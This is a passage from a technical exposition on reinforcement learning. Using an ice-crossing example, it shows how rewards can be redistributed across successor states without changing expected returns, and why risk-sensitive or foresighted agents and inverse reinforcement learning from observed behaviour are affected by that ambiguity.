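With λ = 0.1, crossing is worth −10 log(0.8e⁻¹ + 0.2e³) ≈ −14.6 under A and −10 log(0.8 + 0.2e⁻¹) ≈ 1.35 under B. Going around is worth 1, so the agent goes around under A and crosses under B. Someone who knew how risk-averse the agent was could tell the two reward functions apart from a single choice.

The agent chooses differently under A and B for any λ from about 0.008 to 0.18, so this result doesn't depend on a careful choice of λ. If λ is smaller, the agent is close enough to maximising expected return that it crosses under both. If λ is larger, even the mild uncertainty of B is enough to make it go around, so it goes around under both.

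An agent may also care about the distribution of its returns without being risk-averse in this way. The median return from crossing is 10 under A and 0 under B, so an agent that judges each option by its median return would cross under A and go around under B, the reverse of what the risk-averse agent does. So knowing that an agent responds to more than the mean is not enough to predict how a redistribution will affect it.

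Risk aversion also changes which rewards are interchangeable. When the reward for a safe crossing rose from 10 to 100, the reward for a fall had to drop from −30 to −390 to keep the expected reward the same. For the agent with λ = 0.1, a drop to about −30.7 is enough to keep the value of crossing under A at −14.6, because the fall dominates its calculation and an extra 90 for a safe crossing barely affects the value. The pairs of rewards that are equivalent for this agent lie on a curve instead of the straight line y = 10 − 4x.

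Skalse and colleagues leave the invariances of risk-sensitive objectives to future work, but they do consider tasks in which the reward for a single transition is random. In that case too, the Q-function depends only on the mean reward, so it stays the same if the reward's spread changes or if reward moves between outcomes, as long as the mean is unchanged. Both changes would matter to a risk-sensitive agent.

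### An inventory problem

Researchers routinely replace R(s,a,s') with r(s,a), a redistribution that gives every outcome of an action the same reward. *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (Ma and Yu, 2016) examines how this affects problems where risk matters. *Value-at-Risk*, a term from finance, concerns the chance that a total falls short of a target. The agent may try to maximise its chance of reaching a given target, or to find the highest target it can reach with a given probability.

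The example is a warehouse that holds at most two units of one product and starts empty. In each of two periods, the manager may place an order, which costs 4 plus 2 per unit. Customers then want zero, one or two units, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and pay 8 for each. Any unit left at the end is worth 1. The state is the number of units in stock. The reward depends on the successor state, which shows how many units the manager sold. Ordering two units for an empty warehouse costs 8, so the reward is −8, 0 or +8 depending on sales, with an average of 0.

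Ordering two units when the warehouse is empty and nothing otherwise maximizes the expected total with both the true rewards and the averaged ones. The policy's expected total is 5.625 in both cases, calculated from these figures. Ma and Yu print 6.5625, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison. The standard deviation of the total falls from about 5.0 with the true rewards to 3.0 with the averaged ones.

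The chances of reaching a target differ much more. Ma and Yu report the highest probability that any policy can achieve:

| Target for the total | True rewards | Averaged rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.6875 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |

Averaging also changes how the manager can reach 9. With the true rewards, the manager must sell something in the first period and then order again. Selling nothing in that period, the worst possible start, leaves the manager 8 down and unable to reach 9. With the averaged rewards, selling nothing in the first period is the only way to reach 9. The averaged reward for that period is 0 whatever happens, so the two unsold units appear to have cost nothing, and the manager can sell them in the second period.

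Such differences can persist over a long run, even as good and bad luck cancel out. Ma and Yu extended a similar problem to 500 periods and estimated the distributions with a normal approximation. For a target of around 1,600, the best achievable probabilities still differed by about 0.2. The spread of the total grows with the square root of the number of periods under both kinds of reward, so the ratio of the two spreads doesn't shrink.

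Ma and Yu conclude that researchers should not average the rewards when the objective depends on risk. For methods that only work with state-based rewards, they turn transitions into states, much as in the textbook exercise, which preserves the whole distribution of returns.

### Removing luck from the return

Randomness in the return also makes learning harder for an agent that only wants to maximise the mean, because it usually has to estimate the mean from experience. After n crossings, the standard error of its estimate is 16/√n under A and 4/√n under B. Reducing the error to 0.25, which lets the agent reliably distinguish 2 from 1, takes 4,096 crossings under A and 256 under B. If both outcomes give a reward of 2, one crossing is enough. S'-redistribution can therefore make learning faster or slower without changing any policy's expected return.

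The best choice of D follows from separating the part of the return that the agent's actions caused from the part outside the agent's control. *Skill or Luck?* (2024), which calls the first part skill, introduces the idea with two people who each pick their own lottery numbers. Only one wins, but their expected rewards were the same, so the difference is luck.

The split can be written with the functions already defined. Let

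L(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γV^π(s') − Q^π(s,a)

This is the amount by which a transition turned out better than the action's average, counting both the immediate reward and the prospects in the successor state. Then the return of any trajectory is

G = V^π(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ A^π(sₜ,aₜ) + Σₜ γᵗ L(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁)

We can check this by replacing Q^π with V^π + A^π in the definition of L and solving for R. Each reward is then L + A^π + V^π(s) − γV^π(s'), and when we sum the discounted rewards, all the V^π terms cancel except the first.

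Under reward A, the agent that decides by tossing a fair coin has an expected return of 1.5. Each return is the sum of that average, how much better or worse the decision was than average, and luck. A safe crossing gives 10 = 1.5 + 0.5 + 8, a fall gives −30 = 1.5 + 0.5 − 32, and going around gives 1 = 1.5 − 0.5 + 0. Deciding to cross is worth 0.5 more than the average whether or not the agent falls.

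L averages to zero over successor states by the definition of the Q-function, so subtracting L from the reward is an S'-redistribution. This removes the entire contribution of luck without changing any policy's expected return.

No redistribution can do better. For a given starting state, the variance of the return under π is

Σₜ γ²ᵗ E[A^π(sₜ,aₜ)²] + Σₜ γ²ᵗ E[L(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁)²]

There are no cross terms because each advantage and each luck term averages to zero given everything that came before it. Redistribution changes L to L + D and leaves the advantages unchanged, so it can reduce only the second sum, which is zero when D = −L. For the agent that tosses a coin, the toss contributes 0.25 to the variance, and the total is 0.25 + 128 = 128.25 under A, 0.25 + 8 = 8.25 under B, and 0.25 if crossing always gives a reward of 2.

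In a task with several steps, averaging the immediate reward can make the return noisier. Suppose that under B the agent has to pay for its rescue one step after a fall, and that the payment is worth −10 at the time of the fall. A fall then returns 10 − 10 = 0, the same as a safe crossing, so the return doesn't vary. Replacing both immediate rewards with their average of 2 makes a safe crossing return 2 and a fall return −8, which raises the standard deviation from 0 to 4. L avoids this problem because it includes the value of the successor state.

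The formula for G holds for every trajectory, and the luck terms average to zero, whichever policy chose the actions. This makes the split useful for learning about one policy from data that another policy produced. Direct Advantage Estimation previously needed data from the policy under study. *Skill or Luck?* uses the split to extend the method to data from other policies.

A learner does not know V^π and Q^π in advance, but it can make do with a rough guess. Let f(s,a,s') be any estimate of how good an outcome is, and set

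D(s,a,s') = Σᵤ τ(u|s,a) f(s,a,u) − f(s,a,s')

where u runs over the possible successor states. This D averages to zero whatever f is. Suppose someone guesses that under A a safe crossing is worth 8 and a fall −20, when the true figures are 10 and −30. The average of the guesses is 2.4, so D is −5.6 for a safe crossing and +22.4 for a fall. The corrected rewards are 4.4 and −7.6. Their mean is still exactly 2, and their standard deviation has dropped from 16 to 4.8.

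Errors in the transition probabilities are more serious than poor estimates of the outcomes' values, because they shift the mean return rather than just leaving some noise in it, and collecting more data will not correct the shift. If the same person believes that the ice holds with probability 0.9, the average of the guesses is 5.2 and the corrected rewards are 7.2 and −4.8. Their true mean is 4.8 instead of 2.

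## Deterministic and nearly deterministic environments

S'-redistribution cannot change the reward for going around the ice, because going around has only one possible outcome. The same is true of any action that always leads to the same successor.

If the ice never gives way, crossing always earns 10 under A and 0 under B, while going around still earns 1. The agent should therefore cross under A and go around under B, although every policy had the same expected return under A as under B when the chance of falling was 0.2.

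In a deterministic environment, every action has only one possible outcome in each state, so two reward functions are redistributions of each other exactly when they agree on every possible transition. Such reward functions give every possible trajectory the same return. The distribution of returns is therefore the same, and even a risk-averse agent behaves identically under both. The luck term L is zero on every possible transition, because no outcome can be better or worse than the action's average.

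The Q-function also reveals more. If a leads from s only to s', the definition of the Q-function gives

R(s,a,s') = Q^π(s,a) − γV^π(s')

so the Q-function determines the reward for each possible transition, where in a random environment it determines only an average over several.

Potential shaping still works in a deterministic environment. Skalse and colleagues point out that more potentials can be used there when the reward has the narrower form R(s,a). If an action has several possible outcomes, shaping usually adds a different amount for each, but R(s,a) allows only one value for that action in that state. When the action has only one outcome, shaping adds a single amount, so every potential produces a reward of the form R(s,a). Determinism also simplifies Skalse and Abate's theorem on rankings. Two reward functions then rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by shaping,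 positive scaling and changes to the rewards for impossible transitions.

### Counting the free dimensions

Skalse and colleagues use the term *mask* for a change that lets the reward vary freely on a chosen set of transitions, and they list masks of impossible transitions as a special case of S'-redistribution. In a deterministic environment, S'-redistribution can change only the rewards of impossible transitions, as a count of dimensions shows.

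For each state and action, S'-redistribution leaves |S| − 1 free dimensions. Suppose that k of the successors are possible. The condition that D average to zero involves only the changes on those k transitions, so k − 1 dimensions of freedom lie there. The other |S| − k belong to impossible transitions. The total is

(k − 1) + (|S| − k) = |S| − 1

which does not depend on k. If the whole environment has K possible transitions, adding up over all states and actions gives K − |S||A| free dimensions on possible transitions and |S|²|A| − K on impossible ones.

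For the earlier environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the count works out as follows:

| Environment | Possible transitions | Free dimensions on possible transitions | Free dimensions on impossible transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action has one outcome | 40 | 0 | 360 |
| Two of the 40 state–action pairs have two outcomes, the rest one | 42 | 2 | 358 |
| Every action has three outcomes | 120 | 80 | 280 |
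| Every action can lead to any state | 400 | 360 | 0 |

There are 360 free dimensions in every row. Randomness affects only how they divide between transitions that can happen and transitions that can't.

If the ice never gives way, the trade-off between the rewards for a safe crossing and a fall disappears, and all four free dimensions at the edge of the ice correspond to impossible transitions. The reward for a fall is then as arbitrary as the reward for going around and landing in the ditch, and neither can affect any return unless the transition probabilities change.

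### Rare outcomes

Few real environments are perfectly deterministic, so it helps to see what happens as the chance of a fall shrinks. Call this chance ε. A redistribution must satisfy

(1 − ε) D(far side) + ε D(ditch) = 0

so adding 1 to the reward for a safe crossing means subtracting (1 − ε)/ε from the reward for a fall. The table also shows the adjustment in the opposite direction, which is how far the reward for a safe crossing must drop if the reward for a fall rises from −30 to +10.

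| Chance of a fall | Cut in the fall's reward if a safe crossing gains 1 | Cut in the safe crossing's reward if a fall gains 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.04 |
| 0 | No cut is large enough | 0 |

The number of free dimensions on possible transitions drops from one to zero when ε reaches zero, but the set of equivalent rewards changes smoothly. If the reward for a safe crossing is plotted horizontally and the reward for a fall vertically, the rewards equivalent to A form a straight line through (10, −30). As ε decreases, the line becomes steeper. At ε = 0 it is vertical, so the reward for a safe crossing must be 10 and the reward for a fall can take any value.

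Near that limit, expected returns tightly constrain the reward for the common outcome but barely constrain the reward for the rare one. Suppose an observer knows the expected reward of crossing under A and knows that all rewards lie between −100 and 100. If the chance of a fall is 0.2, the reward for a safe crossing could be anywhere from −22.5 to 27.5. If the chance is 0.01, it must be between about 8.7 and 10.7. In both cases, the reward for a fall could be anything from −100 to 100. As falls become rarer, replacing a large penalty for falling with a large bonus requires a smaller change in the reward for a safe crossing to keep the expected reward the same.

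Equality of expected rewards also becomes less useful to an agent that learns from experience. With a 0.01 chance of falling, A's expected reward for crossing is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−30) = 9.6. A second reward function that gives 0 for a safe crossing and 960 for a fall has the same average. But there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 crossings include no fall, in which case the agent has received 10 every time under A and 0 every time under the second function. If it then keeps picking the action with the best record, under the second function it will always go around and never discover the 960.

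### Agents with foresight

Whether an outcome counts as random depends on what the agent knows when it chooses. In the standard model, the agent sees the result only after acting, but Merlis (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information* that the agent often has some of this information beforehand. For example, a driver may know about traffic on nearby roads before picking a route.

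Suppose the agent at the edge of the ice can tell for certain whether the ice will hold. Under A, it crosses when the ice will hold and otherwise goes around, for an expected return of

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2

Under B, it goes around when the ice will hold and crosses when it will fall, for an expected return of

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8

If crossing gives a reward of 2 whatever happens, foresight does not raise the expected return above 2. Three reward functions that are equivalent for an ordinary agent therefore lead to different returns for an agent with foresight, and A and B lead to opposite behaviour.

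The proof from fair bets does not cover this agent, because it can choose to accept only the bets it will win. Its winnings also have no upper limit, since they grow with the multiple of D added to A. For example, adding 10D instead of D to A gives −90 for a safe crossing and 370 for a fall. The best expected return without foresight is still 2, but with foresight it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 370 = 74.8.

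*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the difference. At each time step, the environment draws one successor for every state-action pair and records them in a table. The agent's current state and action then determine which entry is used. The agent cannot see this table in an ordinary MDP, but an agent with *look-ahead* sees one or more tables before it acts, and what it sees becomes part of its state.

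The edge of the ice thus becomes two states, one where the ice will hold and one where it will break, and the outcome of crossing is certain in each. A redistribution would have to preserve the reward of 10 in the first state and the reward of −30 in the second. In general, every possible successor of an action appears in some table, so D must be zero on every possible transition. With one step of perfect look-ahead, as in a deterministic environment, a redistribution can change only the rewards for impossible transitions.

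This enlargement is always possible, but Merlis warns that the number of states can grow exponentially. Ten risky actions with two outcomes each would split one state into 1,024.

With foresight, the agent's expected return also depends on how the outcomes of different actions are related, which τ doesn't specify. Suppose there are two places to cross, each safe with probability 0.8. If their safety is independent, at least one is safe with probability 0.96, and the expected return under A with foresight is 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 1 = 9.64. If they are always both safe or both unsafe, the second doesn't help and the expected return is 8.2. Each action has the same transition probabilities in both cases, and an agent without foresight can't do better than 2 in either. Pla and colleagues assume independent draws, while Merlis allows the outcomes of different actions to be related.

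A and B can lead to different behaviour even when the agent's foresight is imperfect. Suppose the agent has a forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time, both when the ice will hold and when it will break. Given a forecast of a fall, the probability of one rises from 0.2 to about 0.27. Under A, this lowers the expected reward of crossing to about −0.9, so the agent goes around. Under B, it crosses regardless of the forecast. Its expected return is 2.84 under A and 2 under B.

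### Hidden causes

An outcome can have a definite cause and still be random for the agent. For instance, computer simulations usually generate random events from a *seed*, a number that fixes the whole sequence in advance. If the program picks a new seed for each crossing and the agent can't see it or work it out, the chance of a fall is still 0.2 as far as the agent can tell, so A and B remain equivalent.

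The situation is different if the hidden cause stays the same. Suppose the agent makes the trip on two days, and the ice either holds on both days (with probability 0.8) or breaks on both. On the first day crossing has an expected reward of 2 under A and B alike. On the second day an agent that has crossed once knows what will happen. Under A it crosses again only if the first crossing was safe, and its expected total, without discounting, is

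0.8 × (10 + 10) + 0.2 × (−30 + 1) = 10.2

Under B it crosses again only if it fell, for an expected total of

0.8 × (0 + 1) + 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 4.8

If the ice were new each day, the best total would be 4 under both reward functions. A persistent hidden cause therefore makes their best totals differ once the agent's experience helps it predict the next outcome.

Anyone who infers a reward from behaviour has to model what the demonstrator knew as well as how the world works. An observer who wrongly assumes that the demonstrator could not foresee a fall will treat rewards A and B as equivalent, even though the demonstrator acts differently under each. With perfect foresight, a demonstrator with reward A crosses on 80 per cent of occasions and never falls, while one with reward B crosses on 20 per cent and falls on every crossing. The observer may be able to detect the mistake from the record,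 because neither pattern fits a 0.2 chance of falling on each crossing.

### Language models

Text generation by language models involves both deterministic and random transitions. In the usual formulation, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the same text with that token added. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the transition becomes random when the model ends its turn, because a user's message or a tool's output then enters the text. The paper compares each token's probability under the trained model with its probability before training. If every transition is deterministic, the logarithm of the ratio, multiplied by a constant, can serve as the reward for each token. Random replies add terms that depend on the values of later states, so this quantity no longer gives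 the reward, but it still gives the optimal advantage. Summed over a conversation, the extra terms equal the value of the starting state plus, for each reply, the difference between the value of the state it led to and the average value over possible replies. Like D, those differences average to zero. Tool outputs are not always random. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) treats code execution as deterministic and derives its training method on that basis. Even if a coding agent can't predict a command's output, there is only one possible successor, and so no reward to redistribute, when the same command in the same state always returns the same output.

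## Why behaviour does not reveal the successor-dependent part

Someone who watches an agent cross the ice may want to know whether it minds falling. Under reward A a fall is a disaster, and under reward B it is the only reason to cross. Yet a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 crosses 73 per cent of the time in either case, and watching it for longer does not help. The argument has three steps:

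1. The demonstrator's policy depends on the reward function only through a Q-function.
2. The Q-function depends on the reward function only through the expected reward, r(s,a).
3. Two reward functions with the same r therefore produce the same policy.

The claim about the Q-function follows from the Bellman equation. The claim about the policy is an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions. It holds by definition for Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators, but not for one that dislikes risk or can foresee the outcome. Skalse and colleagues mention a more unusual exception, in which a demonstrator chooses between two equally good actions with a probability whose decimal digits encode the entire reward function, so an observer with unlimited data could recover it. They exclude such cases by assuming that an optimal policy depends only on which actions are optimal.

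The argument shows that behaviour leaves at least S'-redistribution open. How much more it leaves open depends on the kind of demonstrator.

### Demonstrators that make mistakes

Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to S'-redistribution and potential shaping if the observer knows β, the discount and the transition probabilities. They prove the same result for MCE policies. These two transformations don't change the advantages, so they don't affect a Boltzmann-rational policy.

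To show that no other change can escape notice, the proof works backwards from the policy. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, so the advantages of the others follow from how much less often the demonstrator takes them:

A⋆(s,a) = (1/β) [log π(a|s) − log π(a⋆|s)]

Here a⋆ is the action that the demonstrator takes most often in s. At the edge of the ice the probabilities are 0.731 for crossing and 0.269 for going around. Their logarithms differ by 1, so the advantage of going around is −1.

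Now suppose that R₁ and R₂ lead to the same advantages. The values of the states may still differ, so take the difference as a potential, Φ(s) = V⋆₁(s) − V⋆₂(s). Shaping R₁ with this potential changes its Q-function to

Q⋆₁(s,a) − Φ(s) = A⋆(s,a) + V⋆₂(s) = Q⋆₂(s,a)

The shaped reward has the same Q-function as R₂ and hence the same expected rewards. Any difference that remains between them is an S'-redistribution.

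An observer who doesn't know β learns less. If an agent crosses 73 per cent of the time, the advantage of going around could be −1 if β = 1, or −0.2 if β = 5.

For an MCE demonstrator, the policy comes from the soft Q-function:

π(a|s) = exp(Q^soft(s,a)/α) / Σₐ' exp(Q^soft(s,a')/α)

Two soft Q-functions give the same policy exactly when they differ by a constant in each state, B(s). The term with the logarithm in the soft Bellman equation then also changes by B, because

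α log Σₐ exp((Q^soft(s,a) + B(s))/α) = B(s) + α log Σₐ exp(Q^soft(s,a)/α)

Solving the equation for the expected reward r shows that it changes by B(s) − γ Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) B(s'), which is potential shaping with the potential −B, averaged over successor states. Any remaining change in the reward must again be redistribution across successor states.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the result for MCE demonstrators in a form that one can calculate with. The expected rewards that fit an MCE policy are

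r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) v(s')

where v can be any function of states, with v = 0 in terminal states. In the ice crossing with α = 1, the logarithms are −0.31 for crossing and −1.31 for going around. Setting v(s) = 2.31 gives the true expected rewards, 2 and 1, but any other v(s) fits the behaviour as well. The formula produces one number for each state and action. It contains nothing from which to work out separate rewards for a safe crossing and a fall.

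### Optimal demonstrators

A demonstrator that never makes mistakes reveals less about its reward. Its behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy identifies the reward up to what they call *optimality-preserving transformations*. Such a transformation turns R₁ into R₂ if there is a function Ψ(s) with

Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) [R₂(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

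for every state and action, and the two sides are equal exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Since every state has at least one optimal action, Ψ(s) is the largest value that the left side takes for any action. This is the Bellman equation for the optimal value function, so Ψ must be V⋆ under R₂. The condition then says that R₂ has the same best actions as R₁.

R₂ appears in this condition only as an average over successor states. Here x is the reward for a safe crossing, y for a fall and z for going around. The table shows what each kind of data implies about these rewards.

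| What the observer knows | What follows |
|---|---|
| The Q-values of both actions | 0.8x + 0.2y = 2 and z = 1 |
| A Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy that crosses 73 per cent of the time, with β = 1 or α = 1 | 0.8x + 0.2y = z + 1 |
| An optimal policy that always crosses | 0.8x + 0.2y > z |

The conditions get weaker down the table, but x and y always appear in the same combination. A and B satisfy all of them.

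The strict inequality in the last row depends on the assumption that an optimal demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Without this assumption, going around might be just as good as crossing even if the demonstrator never does it, and a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be demanding, but they consider the consequences of getting it wrong mild if the goal is to find a good policy, because the learned reward will not make a bad action optimal.

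Knowing the best actions is usually not enough to rank the other policies. If the agent at the edge of the ice can also wait, an optimal demonstrator still always crosses, and the observer can't tell whether waiting is better or worse than going around. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity exists in all but the smallest problems. They add that two reward functions with the same optimal policies may rank the other policies very differently.

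### Watching where the agent lands

So far the observer has known the policy, which gives the probability of each action. A real observer watches what happens, including whether the agent falls, but seeing the outcome does not help to separate the reward for a fall from the reward for a safe crossing.

It does not, because the demonstrator controls only its actions. The probability of a trajectory is

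P(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) τ(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) τ(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

where P(s₀) is the probability of the starting state. The reward function affects this product only through π, which is the same under A and B. Suppose an observer records 100 trips, with 58 safe crossings, 15 falls and 27 trips around the ice. The probability of this exact record is

0.731⁷³ × 0.269²⁷ × 0.8⁵⁸ × 0.2¹⁵

under both reward functions. An observer who thought A three times as likely as B before watching should think so afterwards. A demonstrator that loves falling does not fall more often per crossing than one that dreads it, because the ice gives way with probability 0.2 for both.

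Skalse and colleagues' general result is that unlimited trajectories from a Boltzmann-rational or MCE demonstrator identify the reward up to S'-redistribution, potential shaping and arbitrary changes to transitions that the demonstrator can never reach. These demonstrators take every action with some probability, so their trajectories eventually reveal the policy in every reachable state. Trajectories can still reveal less about the reward than the full policy does, because the policy also covers unreachable states.

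Trajectories from an optimal demonstrator leave much larger gaps, because it avoids some states. Suppose that going around now leads to a hut, where the agent can rest, and that γ = 0.9. The demonstrator always crosses the ice for an expected reward of 2, so no one sees it in the hut. Resting there could be worth 50, as long as the reward for walking to the hut is below 2 − 0.9 × 50 = −43. More generally, Skalse and colleagues note that rewards in unvisited states are almost unconstrained, but the rewards for entering those states may have to be low enough to offset them, so that the demonstrator still has no reason to go there.

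What the agent does after a fall might seem more informative than the fall itself. Suppose the ditch is not terminal, and the agent can either climb back to the edge for a reward of 0 and try again, or leave and end the episode with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, an optimal agent that always climbs back has a value V at the edge of the ice that satisfies

V = 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9V

so V ≈ 2.39. Seen from the ditch, climbing back is worth 0.9 × 2.39 ≈ 2.15, which is better than leaving for 1. The agent therefore climbs back and crosses again. It does this under A, immediately after receiving −30, as well as under B, after receiving +10. The reward for the fall is already in the past and no longer affects any choice. The risk of another fall does matter, but only as part of the expected reward of crossing, which is 2 in both cases.

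Later behaviour does carry information about what the agent can still gain. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 climbs back about 76 per cent of the time, so the observer can infer that climbing back is worth about 1.15 more than leaving. Both options start from the ditch, so neither includes the reward for arriving there. Neither A nor B predicts that a person who fell once would refuse to cross again. An observer who saw this should suspect that the person had learned something about the ice, or that the model of the demonstrator was wrong.

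Even if the demonstrator can choose between risks, its behaviour does not distinguish reward A from reward B. Suppose it can also cross slowly, with only a 0.1 chance of falling. If the two outcomes earn the same as in an ordinary crossing, crossing slowly has an expected reward of 6 under A and 1 under B, so a demonstrator with reward A prefers it and one with reward B does not. However, a transition reward can give a fall during a slow crossing a different value from a fall at normal speed. Reward B, with an added reward of 5 for either outcome of a slow crossing, fits the behaviour of the demonstrator with reward A perfectly. An observer can rule this out only by assuming that a fall is worth the same however it happens, which is an assumption about the reward function that the behaviour does not establish.

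### Safety limits and other models of choice

The ambiguity extends beyond Boltzmann-rational and MCE policies to a broader class of demonstrators studied by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. Each demonstrator in this class maximises its expected return minus a convex penalty, and the MCE demonstrator's bonus for randomness is one example of such a penalty. A demonstrator may also have to keep the expected total of some quantity, such as accidents, below a limit.

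These demonstrators often reveal less than an MCE demonstrator without limits. In one of the paper's examples, two actions have rewards of 0 and 2, and an MCE demonstrator with α = 1 takes the better one 88 per cent of the time. If a safety rule allows that action at most 75 per cent of the time, the demonstrator takes it 75 per cent of the time and would do the same if the action's reward were 3 or 300, so its behaviour does not show how much better the action is. Even without a limit, when Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the randomness bonus with a penalty on the squares of the probabilities, the demonstrator always takes the better action, and lowering the reward for the other one changes nothing. They conclude that identifying a reward up to potential shaping depends on the randomness bonus and on the absence of binding limits.

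Most of their paper uses rewards of the form R(s,a), but a corollary extends the results to R(s,a,s'). A transition reward fits the demonstrator's behaviour exactly when

R(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + N(s,a,s')

where r is a state–action reward that fits the behaviour and N averages to zero over the successors of each action. The penalty and the safety limits affect which r are possible. They place no restriction on N.

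The functions N form the space of S'-redistributions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give its dimension as n(nm − 1) for n states and m actions, which appears to be a slip. The earlier count, |S||A|(|S| − 1), is nm(n − 1) in their notation. For 10 states and 4 actions, the earlier count is 360, but their formula gives 390.

The corollary also explains why results in different papers can seem to differ on how much behaviour reveals. Skalse and Abate describe rewards of the form R(s,a) as common in practice. In a paper that uses them, the theorem for MCE demonstrators is that behaviour identifies the reward up to potential shaping alone. That theorem is correct, but it is about r. Redistribution is absent because the paper has excluded the part of the reward that behaviour can't reveal, not because the demonstrator's behaviour is more informative.

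### What a learning algorithm returns

An IRL algorithm still has to return some reward function. If that function has a separate parameter for every transition, something other than the demonstrator's behaviour must determine how the reward for an action is divided among the possible successor states.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write IRL as a search for the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best possible score. For an MCE demonstrator, leaving out a term that does not depend on R, the algorithm minimises

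L(R) = max_π [J(π) + α × randomness of π] − J(demonstrator)

Let m_R(s,a) be the discounted number of times that the best policy under R takes action a in state s, and m_E(s,a) the same for the demonstrator. The discounted number of times that the demonstrator makes the transition to s' is m_E(s,a) τ(s'|s,a), and likewise for the other policy. J is the sum of these numbers multiplied by the rewards. A small change in R also changes which policy is best, but this has no first-order effect on the maximum. The derivative of L is therefore

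∂L/∂R(s,a,s') = [m_R(s,a) − m_E(s,a)] τ(s'|s,a)

The bracket is the same for every outcome of an action. If the demonstrator takes an action more often than the current reward predicts, gradient descent raises the rewards for all of the action's outcomes, in proportion to their probabilities. An algorithm that starts from zero therefore always has a reward of the form

R(s,a,s') = c(s,a) τ(s'|s,a)

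where c(s,a) is the running total of the corrections to that action.

At the edge of the ice, the rewards are 0.8c for a safe crossing, 0.2c for a fall and −c for going around. The last has a minus sign because each increase in the frequency of crossing is an equal decrease in the frequency of going around. With α = 1, the algorithm stops when crossing is worth 1 more than going around:

0.8 × 0.8c + 0.2 × 0.2c + c = 1.68c = 1

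This gives c ≈ 0.595.

| Outcome | A | B | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, far side | +10 | 0 | 0.476 |
| Cross, ditch | −30 | +10 | 0.119 |
| Go around, far side | +1 | +1 | −0.595 |

The algorithm receives the same data whether the truth is A or B, so it learns the same reward. That reward suggests that the demonstrator mildly likes falling, though less than reaching the far side. It has the wrong sign for the fall if the truth is A, and it ranks the two outcomes in the wrong order if the truth is B. The safe crossing has four times the reward of the fall only because it is four times as likely.

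The same algorithm gives an odder result for someone who buys a lottery ticket more often than not, when one ticket in ten wins. Starting from zero, it assigns losing nine times as much reward as winning.

The starting point matters because no step of gradient descent moves the reward in the direction of a redistribution. If D averages to zero over successor states, then so does its product with the gradient, summed over the outcomes of an action. In the ice crossing, the quantity 4y − x never changes during training. Starting the reward for a fall at a value other than zero, and the other two rewards at zero, leads to different answers:

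| Starting reward for a fall | Learned: safe crossing | Learned: fall | Learned: go around |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.476 | 0.119 | −0.595 |
| −5 | 0.952 | −4.762 | −1.190 |
| +5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Each of these rewards makes an MCE demonstrator cross 73 per cent of the time, so all of them fit perfectly. In the last row the algorithm changes nothing, since the starting reward already fits. Penalising the sum of the squared rewards would remove the effect of the starting point. But it would again make the rewards proportional to the transition probabilities, because that way of dividing a given expected reward among the outcomes has the smallest sum of squares.

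With limited data, an algorithm can also mistake chance outcomes for the demonstrator's preferences. Suppose it counts complete transitions in a record of 100 trips with 73 crossings, of which 18 end in a fall instead of the expected 14.6. Adding D to the reward raises the demonstrator's recorded total by 18 × 40 − 55 × 10 = 170, while the expected return of every policy stays the same. Adding 10D raises the recorded total by 1,700. Larger multiples of D can therefore reduce the demonstrator's apparent shortfall without limit, so the algorithm keeps raising the reward for a fall. If there had been only 14 falls, it would have kept lowering that reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid the problem by estimating only how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. They take the outcome probabilities from τ, so chance outcomes in the record do not affect how the reward is divided.

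### Planning with a learned reward and interpreting it

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues say that an application tolerates the ambiguity in a type of data if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in that application.

Planning in the same environment passes this test. An agent that crosses with probability p has an expected return of 1 + p under both A and B, and p − 0.595 under the reward that the algorithm learned from zero. These returns differ by a constant, so the learned reward ranks every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or MCE, and the observer has the right model and unlimited data, the learned reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. They call the ambiguity unproblematic in this setting. Data from an optimal demonstrator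 guarantee only that the learned reward has the right optimal policies.

The difference matters when someone interprets the numbers. Suppose an insurer wants to know how much to compensate the demonstrator for a fall. Under the learned reward, a fall is almost as good as a safe crossing, but under A it is 40 worse. Someone studying an animal's behaviour to find out what it seeks and avoids would face the same difficulty.

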